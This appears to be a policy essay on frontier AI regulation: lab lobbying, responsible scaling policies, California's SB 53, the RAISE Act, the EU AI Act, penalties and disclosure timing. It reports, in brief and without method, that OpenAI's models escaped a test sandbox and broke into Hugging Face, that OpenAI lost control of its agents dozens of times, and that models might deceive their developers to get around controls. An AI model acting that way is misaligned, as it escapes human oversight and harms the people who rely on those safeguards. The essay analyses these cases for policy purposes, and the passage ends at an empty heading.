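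A threshold gives much less help to a company just behind the leaders, the kind of rival they have most reason to fear. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown could freeze the leaders' advantage, and whether they are right depends on where the rule starts. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some scale, a rival's scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year, so the rival is a year behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the rival will need two years to reach 100, and the leader's head start doubles. If the rule applies only above 100, the rival still gets there in a year, and by then the leader is 10 points ahead instead of 20. Amodei's reply holds only for the second rule.

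Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the cheaper competitors that regulation could shut out. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that if developers had to pass independent tests before release, only rich companies could afford to take part, and businesses would have to buy access from companies such as Anthropic. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models. Lehane goes further and asks that frontier rules not become rules about open models, which is some evidence against the view that OpenAI's requests are mainly an attack on cheap competitors.

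### Accepting a mild law to avoid a harsh one

Supporting a mild law can also work as insurance against a harsher one. Suppose a lab sees a 30 percent chance of a law that would cost it $10 billion, for an expected cost of $3 billion. If it helps pass a mild law that costs it $1 billion and cuts that chance to 10 percent, its expected cost falls to $2 billion. The lab will campaign for the mild law even if it would rather have no law.

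Leading the Future's changes of position seem to fit this pattern. The super PAC and its sister organisation spent $10 million on a campaign for federal override in 2025. Transformer reports that by mid-2026 the sister organisation had endorsed SB 315, after the bill passed, and the super PAC had endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against the Act's sponsor. Neither endorsement helped to pass a law, but both groups could now point to existing state laws as the reasonable standard when someone proposed a stricter one.

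OpenAI also reversed its position in Illinois, where it backed a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, disappointed many of its employees, and then switched to SB 315. It now encourages states to copy one another's frontier laws so that Congress can eventually adopt the common version. If that federal law also overrode state rules on the same risks, today's fairly light state requirements could become the most that any state could demand. Lehane denies wanting to freeze the requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that he wants a national law to include a way to pause development, which is more than a company would need to offer if it only wanted to avoid stricter rules.

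### Testing two requests

Companies' motives are hard to observe, but four questions can help us infer them: does the proposal burden its sponsor, does it exempt small firms, has the sponsor adopted it before being required to, and does the sponsor still support the bill once legislators have settled the details? The table applies these questions to OpenAI's request for compulsory monitoring and to Anthropic's request, in its July announcement, that governments have a way to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

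| Test | OpenAI: monitoring during development | Anthropic: power to slow or block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the sponsor? | Yes, but OpenAI had already paid much of the cost | Potentially a great deal |
| Exempts small firms? | Yes, under SB 53's revenue threshold | Largely, though it could affect open models |
| Adopted early? | Yes, after its models' break-in | It tests its models, but dropped its general pause pledge |
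| Supports the final bill? | Too early to tell; it fought SB 53 in 2025 | Too early to tell; it hedged on SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53 |

OpenAI does well on the first three tests, but its results are weaker evidence than they seem. It has already built its monitoring, so a law would add little to its costs and more to those of any large rival that hasn't. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could become a "moat" around OpenAI, but that the protections might be necessary anyway. The revenue threshold would exempt most startups, so the rule would most burden other large labs with weak monitoring. A sincere lab would also want to impose costs on those labs.

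The timing of an endorsement also matters. In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills after they had passed the legislature. Newsom could still have vetoed them, so OpenAI's support may have helped. But one of the four imposes duties on companies that make synthetic DNA, so OpenAI could support it without accepting any new burden.

Anthropic's request puts the company itself at more risk. In June, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model, and a month later Anthropic was still asking for governments to have a blocking power. A company that only wanted to hinder its competitors would probably have been less keen by then. However, Anthropic may have been partly protecting itself, because a power tied to independent tests would be more predictable than the one officials had just used.

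Anthropic also wants governments to have the power to impose a pause that it no longer promises to make alone. A lab caught in a race might well ask for this, but Anthropic risks little by asking while Congress is unlikely to agree. Its lobbying will show much more clearly what it wants when a bill with real blocking power is close to a vote and the company has to decide whether to push for it or ask for amendments.

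## Should companies be asked for small feasible measures or for a slowdown?

People who want AI companies to take fewer risks disagree about what to ask for. Some ask for measures that a company could adopt within months at little cost, such as monitoring its own models more closely. Others ask for a slowdown, meaning a law or agreement that limits how fast AI improves. The choice could affect what campaigners can win later, because a legislator may consider the matter settled after granting a small request, or may stop listening after hearing a demand for a slowdown.

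### The debate in 2023

Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the UK government asked the seven companies that had gone to the White House that July to publish their policies in nine areas, including testing, security and research on AI's risks. Reviewers for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored the answers by how well they met the request. Anthropic got 82 percent and Google DeepMind got 75 percent.

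In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that he would have given every company he reviewed an F. He also ranked Anthropic first, but he graded the answers against the danger from AI rather than against what the companies had been asked for. He thought most of the nine requests were fine but few were important. Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the same review, found little in them to compare. For example, one company offered at most $15,000 for reports of flaws and another offered at most $20,000, and Gray asked whether the difference mattered.

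Soares thought a company should stop building stronger models unless it could explain why it really needed to continue, whereas Anthropic had named conditions under which it would stop. He wanted governments to cap computing power, monitor AI chips and halt the development of better ones. Governments would also need a plan for when the leading labs said they could not safely continue and smaller groups were close behind. He proposed that independent actuaries, who price insurance, estimate how dangerous each lab was, so that nobody had to rely on the lab's own assessment.

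In September 2023, METR proposed safety frameworks under the name "responsible scaling policies". It did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes them as a first step that labs worried about the risks could take on their own.

Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's framework, described how that step might lead to a law in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Labs would promise to stop at certain capabilities until they met safety targets, and governments would turn the promises into binding rules. By the time models could seize power from people, researchers would have learned to inspect a model's inner workings well enough to tell whether it was deceiving them. The law would then block any lab whose model failed the inspection. Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction.

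He had several reasons for starting with the labs. If most companies accept a standard and a few refuse, a government can see both the problem and the rule that would fix it. Early successes also make campaigners look influential, which brings them more influence. And companies will give up possible future profits more readily than current ones. This last reason also helps explain why Anthropic later dropped its general pause pledge.

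Hubinger advised supporters of a pause to decide what should end it, and to ask companies and governments to write that condition into their frameworks. He thought officials could not act on a demand to pause without such a condition.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had been refining the idea of frameworks, estimated in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that very good frameworks could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He still wanted regulation. He thought a lasting global pause that covered chip production would cut the risk further, but that a pause in Western training alone might not help, because chips would accumulate for a later burst of progress and development would move to laxer countries. He supported frameworks partly because he expected them to make regulation more likely, and wrote that he would otherwise have had significant reservations.

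Holden Karnofsky, who had not yet joined Anthropic, took a similar position. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but he doubted that enough people shared his fears. He thought people who considered the danger distant or small might still agree to pause if particular warning signs appeared.

Simeon Campos, who was working on European and international AI standards, thought frameworks would do harm by default. Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) compares them with practice in other dangerous industries, which start by deciding how much risk is acceptable. American regulators, for example, expect a reactor design to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's framework specified which abilities called for which safeguards, but gave no figure for the risk that would remain with those safeguards in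 place. Campos argued that without a figure a company could keep changing how much risk it accepted.

Campos wanted companies to call their safety frameworks "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state in each one that governments should not adopt it as policy. Defenders of the frameworks said that later versions would be stricter. Campos replied that nobody had shown an industry improving its rules that much within a few years. Anthropic's later revisions to its promise to pause mostly support his view.

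### The case for small requests

Karnofsky's main argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that advocates should seek "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake. His concern is that a burdensome measure with a modest benefit takes careful employees away from better work and tempts others to follow a rule's wording but not its purpose. It can also turn people against safety measures in general.

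Anthropic's security work is an example of what Karnofsky has in mind. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make it harder to copy a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

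He defends his preference for "ambitious but achievable" goals by arguing that a runner in a five-kilometre race will get a better time by trying to beat a personal best than by trying to set a world record.

Karnofsky has also observed that lawmakers care a great deal about whether a measure would slow the industry down, and so find it much easier to require what companies already do. California's SB 53 fits this pattern. A small measure that one lab adopts can therefore become a legal requirement for all of them. This also gives companies considerable control over the law, since lawmakers who follow existing practice will rarely require anything that every company has refused to try.

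*Ten people on the inside* (Buck Shlegeris, 2025) considers a less cooperative company. Its leaders are in a hurry and mostly disregard the danger of misaligned models, but about ten employees take it seriously. Their measures have to be cheap, use little computing power and create almost no extra rules for their colleagues, or someone will reverse them. The ten could still gather evidence of danger, put some safeguards in place and do research on making models safer.

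Suppose the ten want the company to monitor its AI agents. If monitoring adds 1 percent to the cost of running them and rarely interrupts anyone's work, a manager might approve it in an afternoon. If the ten ask for a three-month delay instead, the manager will refuse and may stop inviting them to meetings. At such a company, a small request is plainly better. But a government could compel this company to slow down, so the example is a much weaker guide to what campaigners should ask of lawmakers.

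### The case for asking for a slowdown

Oliver Habryka thinks the AI safety community made the wrong choice in 2023. In his replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says people could have told officials plainly that AI was already advancing too fast. Most instead worked on tests for dangerous abilities and on promises to act if the tests found any. He estimates about 60 percent of the field's talent and money went into such plans, and calls the effort spent on conditional promises "a huge waste of resources".

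His alternative was mainly a set of measures that would slow development as soon as they took effect, such as liability for harm, a moratorium on new data centres or a tax on AI chips, rather than a sudden pause. He would judge them by how much they slowed the growth of AI's abilities. He also wanted more people to explain to officials that AI could end human life. In his experience, almost every policymaker who thought seriously about this concluded that governments had to prevent superintelligent AI. But policymakers who will discuss extinction at length are probably more receptive than most, so his experience doesn't show how the others would respond.

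Karnofsky disputes Habryka's history. Researchers were testing models for dangerous abilities before anyone proposed conditional promises, the tests have other uses, and he thinks most people in AI safety worked on neither the tests nor the promises. Participants also disagreed about the background of METR's staff. One METR employee wrote that only two or three of the staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety, and another commenter named 14 who had been around the field for years. The 60 percent figure is best read as one well-connected person's impression.

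Hermle and Leicht argued in 2024 that nobody should rely on frameworks. In their view, investors and suppliers of computing power expect a return on the enormous sums they put into AI, so even a well-meaning lab has to behave as if it wanted only profit. They predicted that labs would discard their frameworks once these became inconvenient. They also thought that a legislature that started from a company's framework would consider only ideas the company could accept, and would do better to start from scratch.

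Asking for small measures can also make the danger seem less serious. If a campaigner tells a senator that AI might kill everyone, and then asks only that companies publish a document about it, the senator may reasonably doubt that the campaigner believes the warning. In 2023 some campaigners accused colleagues of causing this confusion by praising frameworks in public while privately believing that development should stop. The accusation doesn't fit Karnofsky, who had published his preference for a pause. But the experiments in which modest environmental programmes weakened demand for strict regulation give the worry some support.

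### How the forecasts turned out

By early 2025, a commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* thought it unlikely that 80 percent of companies could be brought to adopt reasonable frameworks in time. As of December 2025, 60 percent of the companies that had promised a framework at the Seoul summit had published one, regardless of quality.

The participants looked back on their earlier positions when Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge in February 2026. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger wrote that the plan had always depended on regulation, which was "now extremely unlikely to happen". Another commenter told Habryka that his view of frameworks had held up better than their own.

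Karnofsky agreed that some of the original hopes looked untenable, but he thought campaigners for an immediate pause had even more reason to reconsider, because he saw almost no political support for one. He had also changed his mind about timing and now thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a later one, because it would have removed almost no risk and kept researchers from doing a lot of useful safety work.

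| Who and when | What they expected or hoped | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2023 | Governments would turn frameworks into hard limits | Three American states require frameworks, but the companies still write them |
| Hermle and Leicht, 2024 | Labs would discard frameworks once inconvenient | Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge; OpenAI partly kept its promise to halt |
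| Karnofsky, February 2026 | No frontier lab would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy | OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, and its policy called for a halt |
| Habryka, February 2026 | "If-then commitments are dead" | OpenAI's commitment came into play six months later |

OpenAI's pause counts a little against three of these forecasts. It counts only a little because OpenAI might have paused even without its promise.

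The political mood then changed. By September 2026, legislators thought restricting AI would win them votes, and the heads of four labs had endorsed a slower pace. This went against Karnofsky's view of what was possible, although he had written that the mood he described might not last. Anthropic's new framework already included recommendations for the whole industry, under which developers would have to make a case that their risks were low, somewhat as drug companies do. Karnofsky had said he would support these recommendations if political will surged.

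Habryka had been more accurate. He wrote in February that support for slowing AI was already about as strong as he had expected in 2023, or slightly stronger. Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation statement was also the kind of plain warning Habryka recommends. But people heard that warning two months after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test, and they might have ignored it a year earlier. If alarming events changed opinion, neither those who wrote frameworks nor those who called for a slowdown can take much credit.

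When the mood changed, the small measures were closer to ready than a slowdown was. Labs had already worked with outside evaluators, and a House bill proposed to put evaluators inside the companies. The executives who endorsed a slower pace had no common text to sign, and Hubinger had earlier made a similar complaint about campaigns for a pause. Habryka could fairly answer that the executives would have had a text if more people had spent three years drafting terms for a slowdown.

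California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Habryka counts as the closest that direct regulation came to success, but later signed the much milder SB 53. SB 53 may have become law because it required less of companies, though SB 1047 may also have helped it by making it seem moderate.

### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about political facts. Suppose the AI race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, which a package of small measures would reduce by 2 percentage points and a slowdown would reduce by 6, whether or not the package is also adopted. Suppose also that campaigners can ask for only one of these, and that if they ask for the package, they will certainly get it and a slowdown may still follow.

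| Situation | Chance of a slowdown if they ask for it | Chance of a slowdown after the small package | Risk removed by asking for the slowdown | Risk removed by asking for the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little political will | 10% | 5% | 0.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Strong will, which small measures use up | 50% | 10% | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Strong will, which small measures build | 50% | 60% | 3.0 points | 4.4 points |

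Karnofsky's description of early 2026 resembles the first row, Habryka's argument fits the second, and Hubinger hoped in 2023 for something like the third. The September mood makes the first less plausible but doesn't distinguish between the other two. The environmental experiments favour the second. The state laws that followed the companies' frameworks favour the third, though nobody knows what those states would have done without the frameworks.

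Campaigners can often ask for both, and Hubinger recommended pressing companies and governments at the same time. The choice is hardest for people with limited time, such as a researcher deciding where to work or an adviser with ten minutes in a senator's office.

The two sides also differ on whether partial safety measures help. Karnofsky expects each improvement to lower the risk somewhat. Soares thinks today's methods of building AI probably cannot produce superintelligence safely. If he is right, better monitoring might expose the danger sooner, but it couldn't make the finished system safe, and the 2 points in the example would shrink towards zero.

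The speed of progress also matters, though it doesn't clearly favour either small measures or a slowdown. Habryka wrote in February that the best place to stop would have been roughly the level of ability he expected AI to reach in early 2027. Two years earlier, he had thought that level was more than three years away. Fast progress leaves less time for small steps to add up, which is especially a problem for a plan like Hubinger's, in which companies, governments and scientists each have to finish their part in turn. But a law or treaty to slow AI also takes time, whereas a lab can install a monitor in weeks.

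People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about values. If small measures cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 8, Karnofsky could call that progress, while Campos would say that the company still had no right to proceed. Campos wrote that if a company cannot rule out a 1 percent risk of extinction, an honest name for its policy might be "catastrophic scaling". Christiano also thought it reasonable to say that a private company causing such a risk was not acting responsibly, yet he supported frameworks as an improvement. Someone with a strict view of what is acceptable can therefore support a small step, as long as they don't describe it as enough.

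They also disagree about how much a company's losses should count. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic should give its business needs real weight, partly because it would otherwise stop being competitive. Soares would make labs pay the people they endanger. Karnofsky has a financial stake in Anthropic, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully. But companies wouldn't be the only ones to lose from a slowdown. A patient whose disease AI might help cure could lose years by waiting, and has no more say in the decision than the people labs put at risk.

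## What changes when a promise becomes a legal duty?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have gone part of the way towards the binding rules that Evan Hubinger hoped for in 2023. The American laws require large AI companies to publish a framework and follow it, but each company still decides what to promise in it. Companies therefore have a new incentive both to keep their promises and to make weaker ones.

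### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply only to those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the dangers of using a model internally. It must then follow that framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

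SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A company with a very high threshold for danger and weak safeguards can comply if it describes them openly and applies them. It can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*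 explains that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can show it meets these duties by signing the Code of Practice and following its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries only where doing so helps assess or reduce the risk. Regulators may therefore learn more under the EU's rules than under California's, and the public may learn less.

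| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with over $500m in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500m in revenue | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Framework goes to | The public | The public | The AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
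| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission |

### A reason to promise less

Suppose Alder, the invented lab, is considering a promise never to release a model until outsiders have tried and failed to break its safeguards. The promise would bring Alder recruits and goodwill worth $20 million. Alder sees a 30 percent chance that it will one day break the promise, which would cost it $50 million in bad publicity. The expected cost is $15 million, less than the benefit, so Alder makes the promise.

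Now suppose a law adds $40 million in penalties and legal costs for breaking the promise. The promise's expected cost rises to $27 million, so Alder does better to write that it "may" seek outside tests. If Alder had already made the promise and couldn't withdraw it, the law would instead give Alder a stronger reason to keep it.

If lawmakers specify what a company must promise, the company can't escape the penalty by promising less, but SB 53 specifies only the subjects that a company's promises must cover.

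Vague wording also helps a company defend itself against accusations of breaking the rules. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, the company could point to the ambiguity in its own framework, a defence that clearer wording would have weakened. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

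### Anthropic's two policies

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, and the Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

Gallagher of the Midas Project argues that Anthropic treated the law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments". She describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, because the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

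When it published the document, Anthropic explained that its voluntary policy sets out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This is a reasonable purpose, because if California could fine Anthropic for missing any goal in the policy, the company's lawyers would want to delete the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the company thinks is necessary. The drawback is that the state can't penalise Anthropic for breaking its most demanding promises.

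Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon such commitments "quietly". Within two months it had dropped its general pause pledge, though it explained the change openly and at length. Making the old policy its legal framework would not have saved the pledge, because SB 53 would have required only that Anthropic publish the new version with its reasons, which it did anyway. But if the pledge had been in the legal framework and Anthropic had left it there, built a model that called for a pause and carried on regardless, the attorney general could have sued.

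The legal document goes further than the voluntary one in covering cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy had dropped all three. The law may therefore have kept Anthropic writing about dangers it no longer prioritized in its own policy. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports contain broadly the information that California and the EU expect companies to give regulators, so the two sets of documents overlap more than Gallagher's criticism suggests.

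### What a violation costs

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or about eight minutes of that revenue. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) shows the same cap in the current code.

Lawmakers had considered much larger penalties. An earlier draft of SB 53 set a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The table applies the 10 percent rate to a model trained with $1 billion of computing power.

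| Law | Maximum penalty | Time in which Anthropic takes in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1m | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3m | 23 minutes |
| RAISE Act before amendment, later violation | $30m | 4 hours |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100m | 13 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |

Revenue overstates what a company can afford, because much of it goes on computing power and salaries. The fine is better compared with the cost of obeying the law. If keeping a promise delayed a launch by two weeks, and the delay cost Anthropic 5 percent of its revenue over that time, the company would lose about $130 million. The state would have to prove about 130 violations, and win the maximum fine for each, to take as much. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might count each misleading statement or each day separately. Even so, a company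 that cared only about the fine would probably still launch.

A company has other reasons to obey the law. An attorney general who suspects a violation can demand internal documents, and a lawsuit may occupy senior staff for years. Business customers often require their suppliers to comply with the law, so a ruling against a lab could lose it contracts as well as embarrass it. A manager who would reinterpret a company policy may also be much less willing to approve something a lawyer calls illegal.

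SB 53 also makes exposure more likely. A company may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company. They must share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses, so a director can't easily claim not to have known.

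Anthropic would have gained very little by writing a second, thinner framework if it had risked only $1 million fines. Perhaps its lawyers expected a violation to have other serious consequences. Or they may just have followed the usual legal practice of promising as little as possible in a binding document.

### When a safety claim is false

SB 53 also prohibits AI companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban appears to cover claims about voluntary policies too, because it isn't limited to statements about the framework the law requires. Anthropic can miss a goal in its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating SB 53, but it can't knowingly make a false claim that it met the goal.

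Older laws against deceiving customers cover many of the same claims. The US government has long treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as deception, even where no law required the company to have one. California has now applied this kind of law to AI safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

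The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant monitoring, although it had failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, and has since admitted that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

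No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. California's unfair-competition law has also long allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled. If a court counted this way and found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

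Executives can also be sued. Florida's suit against OpenAI over harm to people who used ChatGPT names Sam Altman personally and includes four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*).

American securities law also prohibits a company that sells shares from misleading investors about facts that would matter to a reasonable buyer. This applies to private sales too, but a listed company has many more shareholders who can sue, and a public share price makes their losses easier to measure. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Investors sued over the company's earlier statements about its safety record and settled for $265 million.

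Anthropic's shares now trade publicly. If a listed lab worth $500 billion lost 2 percent of its value when a false safety claim came to light, its shareholders would lose $10 billion. Those who bought shares while the claim inflated the price could try to recover their part of the loss. Such claims are a much larger threat to a lab than SB 53's fine.

But securities law protects people who bought shares, not people whom a model might harm. A lab can comply by warning investors that its models may escape control, without changing what it does. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over general assurances such as "we take safety seriously", because they don't expect investors to rely on them. A specific promise about a specific test creates more legal risk, so labs again have a reason to prefer vague promises.

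### Who should write the standard?

The case for letting companies write their own frameworks is that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes how lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the government checks their claims.

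Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, has defended SB 53 for similar reasons. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should lead.

The Hugging Face attack seems to support Ball at first. SB 53 requires companies to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, but seven months after the law took effect, its definition of those incidents did not cover one of the most alarming so far. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the attack fell short of the threshold. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially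 higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, which is debatable because the test measured hacking ability and nobody had asked the models to escape.

However, the speed of AI progress explains only part of the gap. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators also chose to narrow several categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

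Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but she replies to Ball that companies will then write their own, and that these will drift towards the weakest. She compares AI with accounting. A non-profit board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules for American companies, because nobody would trust a company to write the rules for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would decide what results it wants and license private bodies to compete at developing ways to achieve them.

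I find Gallagher's reply persuasive on who should write the standards, but it doesn't solve the problem Ball raises. Unlike accountants, who agree on how to count money, AI experts don't agree on how to show that a model won't deceive its makers, and an independent board would have the same trouble. The private bodies in Hadfield and Clark's scheme might also compete for the labs' business by being lenient, unless the government watched them closely.

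California may now move towards Gallagher's position. On 18 November 2026, a state report recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent checks that they comply (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Hadfield advised on the report. If the legislature agrees, a company could still make its legal promises brief, but it could no longer use them to set itself a lower standard than the state's.

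### Whether anyone is watching

Companies in other industries have faced a similar mixture of self-regulation and law. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) examined when American industrial plants that had committed to policing themselves actually improved. It covered plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do so.

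Regulators don't choose at random which plants to watch, so the study can't fully separate the effect of surveillance from other differences between them. Its results still fit King and Lenox's finding that chemical companies did little with a programme nobody enforced. They also suggest that a law like SB 53 will work least well on the companies that most need it. A lab that wrote a framework in 2023 because its founders believed it needed one may follow it with little supervision. xAI broke its own honesty limit within about a week, and a duty to publish another framework is unlikely to change its behaviour unless someone checks.

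SB 53 gives the state few ways to check whether companies comply. The state receives reports, reads what companies publish and hears from employees who come forward, but the law doesn't provide for inspectors to visit labs. New York could become stricter without passing another law, because the amended RAISE Act gives its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad authority to write and enforce rules.

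## Would it help to require disclosure at set intervals instead of at each release?

Lawmakers can change when a company must disclose something without changing the rest of the rule. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report on a model when it releases that model. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued that release is a bad time to require disclosure and that companies should report on a regular schedule instead. He wanted much the same information, so his proposal shows how much the timing of a request can matter.

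### What is wrong with the release date

Labs launch models in a hurry. Greenblatt expects that if each launch requires a safety report, managers will demand the report by launch day even if its quality suffers, and safety researchers will waste effort rushing to finish it.

He also thinks most of the risk comes from internal deployment, at least until AI has large and obvious effects on the economy or on military power. By the time a company releases a model, its staff may have used it for months, and a thief could already have copied it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, and that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Internal versions can also be more dangerous than public ones.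 *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes labs using versions that comply with any request, and internal models that may have access to private code and be able to start training runs.

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone doesn't trigger a public report. Greenblatt worries that people working under such a rule will start to act as if an unreleased model were safe, even if they know better.

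He would prefer quarterly reports or, failing that, a report within a fixed time after each release, such as a month. The quarterly reports would also cover some unreleased models, such as those clearly more capable than the company's public ones that staff have used for longer than a set period. Companies could wait a few months before disclosing such a model so they don't have to reveal a future product.

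A stricter rule would require the report before staff start using a new model. Greenblatt opposes this for now, because it would make the rush worse and companies would resist revealing models they haven't released. The start of internal use would also become harder to define as training and internal use grow more complicated. But Delaney and colleagues want a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

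Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview gives Greenblatt some support. The company introduced a 24-hour review before letting the model work more widely as an agent internally. But the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A report written that day would have left it out.

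### One model under two rules

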